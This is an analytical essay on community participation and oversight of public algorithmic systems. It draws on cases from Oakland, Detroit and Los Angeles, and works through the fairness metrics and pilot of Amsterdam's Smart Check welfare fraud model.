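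The campaigner also described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to testify repeatedly without responding to them harms them by wearing down their ability to act politically. Her remark alone can't establish how common such exhaustion is, but agencies that count meetings as a benefit seldom consider the burden on the people who attend.

### Oakland put review first

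Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a planned surveillance centre at its port. Under a later ordinance, the city council must approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation, and it can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected.

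Unlike in Detroit's 2017 purchase, the public review comes before the police have the technology, and the city has to justify buying it. The police must also report on their use of it every year.

The commission had a duty to check, but it still depended on the police for information and had too little to do the job well. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by failing to hand over documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to chase city departments for records.

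The Oakland commission's authority was also limited. It advises and the council decides, which probably puts it at placation on Arnstein's ladder. Pandey and Saxena still treat Oakland as the most successful of their three cases, because the council can't act without going through the commission, but they don't name a system that the commission stopped or changed. Oakland's and Detroit's laws both have an exception for urgent circumstances, so having one can't explain any better result in Oakland.

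### What official records leave out

Pandey and Saxena attribute these disappointments to what they call the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories for that record in advance, often in a contract or a reporting template. It might record how many people came to a meeting and what they said about data security, but have no category for a demand not to use the system at all. That demand then goes unrecorded, and the agency can still truthfully report that it consulted the public.

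At the benefits office, for example, a facilitator's form might have spaces only for comments on the letter, the website and privacy. If most of the claimants at a meeting said that the office shouldn't score them, the report to managers might still read "42 attended; some privacy concerns". This could happen even if the facilitator was honest and filled in the form exactly as her manager asked.

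To test the idea, the two researchers coded their 22 documents on Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland for who speaks, which words describe the public's input, how officials justify their decision and where in the text the public appears. They also compared official texts with documents from community groups, public testimony and records of campaigns to see what was missing. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't measure how closely their coding agreed.

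This method can show what a document omits, but not that officials never heard the missing demand or that they would have acted differently if the document had included it. It also doesn't measure what happened to the people the systems affected.

The Detroit case fits the theory rather badly. Pandey and Saxena say the record preserved opposition to renewing the face recognition contract and lost the demand not to deploy. But anyone who opposes renewal is asking the city to stop using the technology. Pandey and Saxena's account of the hearing also comes from a local radio station's report, not the council's minutes. The council seems to have understood the demand and rejected it, and a better form wouldn't have prevented the rejection.

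To its credit, their theory makes a risky prediction. They say it would be refuted if even one well-designed process had given a community real accountability over a deployed public AI system without legal authority from outside, and they found none.

### Los Angeles redesigned its housing score

Los Angeles has far more homeless people than homes to offer them, and federal rules require it to set priorities. For about a decade it used a survey called the VI-SPDAT, which gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. The score could influence whether someone got a permanent home quickly, waited for years or never got one, according to Route Fifty's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023). Caseworkers could argue for a person whose score seemed too low.

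In 2018 a city committee on Black people experiencing homelessness called for research into whether such surveys treated them unfairly. University researchers then spent three years on a redesign, which they describe in CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). They worked with an advisory board, almost three quarters of whose members had been homeless. A second group represented funders and the agencies that would have to use the redesigned survey.

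The board and the agencies helped the researchers define vulnerability, which the new tool would predict, as the risk of "adverse events", such as jail, a hospital stay, a psychiatric hold or death. When the researchers presented an early version, the two groups found it too short and thought it left out important subjects, so the researchers changed it.

The board also rewrote questions. The old survey asked people whether anyone had forced or tricked them into doing things they didn't want to do, and whether they sold their medication. Someone who feared punishment might answer no and so get a lower score. The new wording tells people that a yes won't get them into trouble. Board members voted on different versions and tested them by acting out interviews. They also helped turn complaints about the interviews into new instructions, such as not using the survey at a first meeting.

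The redesign cut the survey from 35 questions to 19. By the researchers' measures, the new survey was 11 percent more accurate than the old one, which had been little better than a random guess. Bias against Black clients fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent, and bias against Latino clients from 3.2 to 0.2 percent. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, both groups liked the new version.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from participation. The researchers calculated the accuracy and bias figures by reweighting existing answers to the old survey. Data scientists could have done that without an advisory board, though they might have chosen a different outcome to predict. The board's most distinctive contribution was the wording, and the pilot was too small to show whether that led to fairer housing decisions. If people now answer more openly, weights based on the old answers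 may fit less well. CESTTRR recommends regular checks on who gets housed.

The board also had no power to make the agency adopt its work. In December 2020, the company behind the old survey had told cities to phase it out. In early 2023, the news site The Markup reported that the survey gave Black and Latino people lower scores, and the city council unanimously demanded a reform plan by that April. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that the agency missed the deadline and was still using the old survey in February 2024. By then, however, the agency had made the score less important, so that anyone with eight points or more could get priority.

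*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (August 2025) reported that many providers still used the old survey. By April 2026, more than two years after the researchers published their design, the county was training staff on a 19-question replacement, according to LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026).

In Los Angeles, homeless people gained influence over the tool's design but no authority over its use. Their influence counts against the broader claim that agencies consult people and then deploy their systems largely unchanged, but because they lacked authority, the case doesn't quite refute Pandey and Saxena. The board couldn't decide that the city should stop ranking homeless people, and the researchers point out that a fairer ranking doesn't create more homes.

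A smaller project in Montréal measured the effect of participation more directly. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an image generator for designing public spaces, which researchers adjusted using preferences gathered with 30 community organisations. Residents then compared its pictures with those of the original model. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and had no preference in the other 1,100. So the participants changed the system's output in a direction that some residents liked, although this was a low-stakes research project.

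### Which powers made a difference

The table places the main cases roughly on Arnstein's ladder.

| Case | What affected people could do | Nearest rung | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 1960s | Comment on a plan | Consultation | Planners replaced the programme |
| Detroit, 2020 | Testify about software already in use | Consultation | The council extended the contract |
| Oakland | Review purchases before the council votes | Placation | Police need approval, but the commission struggled to get documents |
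| Los Angeles | Help choose the outcome and rewrite the questions | Between placation and partnership | A new survey replaced the old one by 2026 |

The level of participation doesn't predict the result very well, since consultation changed the plan in Denver but not in Detroit. The agency's goals seem to matter more. Denver's planners wanted to help poor shoppers and learned of a better way to do it. The homelessness agency in Los Angeles had helped to commission the research into its own survey. In Detroit, opponents were asking the police to give up something the police wanted to keep.

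This suggests that both arguments for participation are partly right. An agency that shares people's goal can learn a lot from them without giving up any power, provided it asks them before choosing what to predict and keeps asking as the design changes. But if the goal itself is the problem, people need a way to stop the agency.

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind Oakland's partial success: the power to refuse was written into law before any particular proposal, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the city bore the burden of proof, and there was a review every year. The lawsuit suggests that paid staff and an enforceable right to documents should be added. Participatory design had similar support when it began in Scandinavian workplaces, where trade unions could back up workers' demands about new technology.

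Better records are another possible remedy. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, studied the documents of four urban AI projects and found that they seldom linked a person's contribution to a particular change in the system. The paper proposes a public ledger to record this link and turn complaints into tests that developers would rerun on each new version. Community representatives could also hold vouchers that let them pause a feature. A ledger would make it much harder for an agency to claim that people had influence when they had none. But it records changes to a system, so it has no obvious place for a demand not to build one, and Pandey and Saxena would expect it to filter out that demand, as any other form would. The vouchers are more promising, if the agency has to honour them.

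Los Angeles could find out what its advisory board contributed without spending much. A second team of data scientists could design a survey from the same records without a board, and the city could compare how well the two surveys identify people who later come to harm. The comparison should use several definitions of harm, because a test based only on the board's definition would favour the board's survey. To test the wording, caseworkers could ask a random half of new clients the old questions and the other half the new ones. The city would not use these answers to make housing decisions during the test.

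Measuring the effect of the power to refuse requires a different comparison. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed surveillance laws broadly similar to Oakland's. A researcher could list the technologies that police in those places proposed to buy before and after the law, and do the same for comparable places without one. The list should show whether each proposal passed unchanged, gained new restrictions or failed, and how often police used the emergency exception. Counting only refusals would understate the law's effect, because police who expect to lose a vote may never ask for one. Comparing commissions with paid staff to those that rely on volunteers would also show whether Oakland's main problem was the law itself or the lack of anyone to enforce it.

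## Amsterdam's welfare model: a test with disclosure, review and consultation in place

In every case so far, at least one of the three safeguards was weak or missing. Amsterdam's Smart Check comes closest to having them all. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed this model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. It gave journalists the code when they asked, tested the model for bias, had staff review each flag and consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The city abandoned Smart Check after a single pilot of a few months, though it should have done well if opacity, weak oversight and exclusion explain most failures.

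### What the city built

Normally an Amsterdam caseworker reads each application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. A city policy adviser says more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city wanted a model to do the caseworker's first reading, flag fewer people and be right more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

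The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. A score above 0.56 made an application "investigation-worthy".

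The training data had two weaknesses, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Staff had judged more than half of the past cases worth investigating, although in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare. The city also admitted that this judgement was subjective, so if staff had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model could reproduce that bias.

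Amsterdam took more precautions than any other agency in these cases. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all reviewed and approved the plan. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

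Applicants also learned about the model from the application form, which let them opt out. Nobody opted out, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling. Some may have feared that refusing a fraud check would look suspicious.

### The council's advice to stop

The Participation Council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age.

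But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3 percent were fraudulent. It then stopped taking part.

The 3 percent figure is relevant to whether the city should have been scoring everyone, but it doesn't show how many of the model's flags would be wrong, because Smart Check looked for any application that deserved a closer look, including those with honest mistakes. The city carried on without the council's approval. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, later said the council would probably never have given it because there was "too much emotion" in the group.

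### A trial without consequences

The developers first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The model was biased. It was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

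The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports considered the model's bias against vulnerable groups worse overall. Still, rejecting the model meant relying on a human process that the city now knew was also biased.

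### Four measures of the same bias

Whether the model was biased against foreigners depends on what one counts. The table gives the figures for the first model.

| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
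| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, how many are wrongly flagged? | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | Of the people it should leave alone, how many does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

These percentages are enough to work out the outcomes for every 1,000 applicants. Among non-Dutch applicants, for example, the 17.68 percent who were wrongly flagged made up 43.88 percent of those who didn't need investigating. So 40.3 percent of the group (17.68 ÷ 0.4388) didn't need investigating, and 59.7 percent did.

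| Of every 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigating, and the model flagged them | 354 | 209 |
| Needed investigating, but the model missed them | 243 | 261 |
| Didn't need it, but the model flagged them | 177 | 137 |
| Didn't need it, and the model left them alone | 226 | 393 |

The model flagged 531 non-Dutch applicants and was wrong about 177, or one in three. It flagged 346 Dutch applicants and was wrong about 137, or two in five, so a flag was more reliable when the applicant was not Dutch. But the 177 came from only 403 non-Dutch applicants who should not have been flagged, while the 137 came from 530 such Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application was therefore 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position.

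The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, as in the earlier example of two groups of defendants. Staff had judged 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, compared with 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. This choice is defensible, but it doesn't protect everyone equally. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, it would flag 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who should not be flagged, compared with 28 percent of the Dutch ones.

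All these figures also depend on the staff's judgement of who needed investigating. If staff wrongly decided that some foreigners did, the model's flags on those people count as correct, and its real false positive rate for foreigners is higher than 43.88 percent. None of the four measures can reveal such errors.

### Which measures cannot be equal together

Let *b* be a group's base rate, here the share of applicants who need investigating. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share who don't need it:

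false positive share = (1 − *b*) × false positive rate.

If two groups have different base rates, a model can't have the same false positive share and the same false positive rate for both groups unless it never wrongly flags anyone.

A similar conflict involves the miss rate, the share of people needing investigation whom the model overlooks. The model correctly flags *b* × (1 − miss rate) of a group. Multiplying that by the number of wrong flags for each right one gives the false positive share, and dividing by 1 − *b* gives the false positive rate:

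false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × (1 − miss rate).

When two groups have different base rates, and some of the model's flags are right and some are wrong, the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the miss rate can't all be the same for both groups. Any two can match if the third differs enough.

A model could also flag 400 of every 1,000 people in each group, 140 of them wrongly. The share flagged, the false positive share and the false discovery rate would be the same for both groups, but the false positive rate would be 35 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones.

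Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A biased model can become fairer on every measure in a set, even though perfect equality on all of them is mathematically impossible for some sets. Suppose the developers found a new feature that helped the model catch 250 of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating instead of 209, but also raised three more false alarms. The gap between the groups would shrink on all four measures in the first table.

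Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist, studied such measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she concluded that they can show how large a difference is but not whether it is justified.

### Reweighting the past

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. The developer gives each of those 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of those 60 a weight of five sixths, so both groups contribute 50. She gives the remaining 60 Western applicants a weight of five sixths and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants a weight of 1.25, so they also total 50 in each group. In the weighted data,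 nationality no longer predicts who was judged worth investigating, so a feature that only stood in for nationality is of little use to the model.

After Amsterdam applied weights that followed this pattern, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city had wanted. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

Disparities grew on measures and for groups that the city hadn't focused on. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that difference increased. The city later said that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

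Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group.

### The live pilot

The model began scoring real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, lists April to July. City councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, after staff had worked on it for several years.

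Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about 26 percent. Staff then answered six checklist questions about each flagged application, such as whether the three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. They could pass it to an investigator or return it for normal processing. Another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners. Investigations rose instead of falling, and flagged applications were barely more likely to deserve investigation than under the old process.

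The model may have flagged too many applicants because its threshold suited the training cases. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 percent difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men. A gap at least that large would appear about 13 percent of the time even if the model treated men and women identically. The reviewers may also have contributed, because their judgement determined which flags counted as wrong. If they confirmed flags on foreigners more readily, the model would appear to make fewer mistakes about foreigners.

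Accounts of the pilot also differ on how well the model performed. Çapkurt cites a January 2024 letter in which the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, said that it had selected applications more effectively than staff did. Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center both say that it did no better, but they disagree about how the pilot was run. The Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare the model's fairness with.

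De Koning and some colleagues wanted another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Groot Wassink told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The project had cost roughly €535,000, including Deloitte's fee.

### Did the safeguards fail?

On one reading, Amsterdam did everything critics ask for and still built a biased model. The case does count against the idea that disclosure and review make a system fair. The model was readable, but its bias appeared only when the city counted wrongly flagged people in each group. Three reviewing bodies approved a plan that didn't work. The Algorithm Register wasn't much help either. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still repeats the pre-pilot claims that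 it treats groups more equally than staff do and selects applications better.

The opposite reading is that the safeguards worked, because the city noticed the problem and stopped the pilot. The facts favour this reading if the claim is about how long a failure lasts. The opacity and oversight views mainly explain why errors persist, and this one didn't. Smart Check scored fewer than 1,600 people over a few months, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years and Robodebt pursued 433,000 people. Amsterdam had decided in advance to watch for bias in the pilot, and the official who received the results had the authority to act on them.

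The role of disclosure is less clear. The journalists published their analysis in June 2025, long after the pilot had ended, so its publication can't have caused the decision. But Groot Wassink knew that outsiders had the code, and he mentioned the criticism he expected. The prospect of defending the figures in public may have been enough to prompt the decision.

### Advice without a veto

People who blame the exclusion of affected people can argue that Amsterdam never tried their remedy, because the Participation Council could change the list of variables but not the decision to have a model. Most consultations in other cities had the same limit. The council's members had warned that the system might discriminate, and the pilot partly supported this concern. A veto in March 2022 would have spared 1,582 people the experiment and saved the city some of the money.

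This seems right about the council's lack of power, but a veto would have left the biased human process in place. One council member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Her group wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a claimant's life, and officials' distrust.

The City of Amsterdam later described the consultation in its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which presents Smart Check as a case of citizens giving "valuable input" on design and use. This official account mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but leaves out that the citizens had asked the city to do so.

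In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city abolished the council. The city's official notice, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the council wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. A successor followed a year later. Under the city's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new council can give advice without being asked, and the city must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time. Like the old council, it has no veto, and the old council's former members can't join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who had experience of opposing a model.

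### The task and the aim

De Zwart thought no model could have done this job, because nobody can predict citizens' future behaviour from data about the past. That argument only partly fits Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already contained a problem. An investigator can check that within weeks, whereas nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

The pilot is weak evidence on whether a model can do better than caseworkers. A model trained on 3,400 subjective judgements, with the wrong threshold, did about as well as they did. The information on an application form may not support anything better, or the city may have needed clearer labels, more typical training cases and the extra year that de Koning asked for. Weerts thinks such systems may be feasible in some cases, but doubts that they are efficient once an agency has paid for all the experts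 it needs.

Others object to the aim. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied. A councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the money might have been better spent on staff to talk to people in person. These are strong criticisms of the city's priorities, and nobody seems to have asked the city council to choose between these options before the work began.

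The aims view, though, explains this failure rather poorly. An organisation that cared mainly about recovering money would have had good reason to keep a system that increased investigations and was expected to save millions, but Amsterdam dropped it. The city did point to one aim it couldn't change, because national welfare law "obliges municipalities to punish" people. That obligation would have shaped what happened after a flag whichever model the city used.

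### What one city cannot settle

Amsterdam adopted its safeguards voluntarily, to avoid another scandal. The national government had fallen over the childcare benefits scandal in 2021, and the exposure of Rotterdam's model came just before the pilot. Amsterdam's anxiety about discrimination might have led it to stop a biased model even without a public register or a consultation. A less anxious city might have run the same bias tests and then picked whichever of the four measures looked best. Amsterdam also introduced the safeguards together, so the case can't show what each one added.

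The case also does not show that stopping was fairer than continuing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision", because it returned applicants to caseworkers with biases of their own. Amsterdam promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

The city has at least planned a better way to measure them. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, an undated draft letter apparently from 2024, Groot Wassink told councillors that enforcement staff would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The city could have compared the model's bias with its staff's on the same terms if the pilot had included a random sample and left some applications to caseworkers alone. The people checking the applications would also have needed not to know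 who or what had selected each one.
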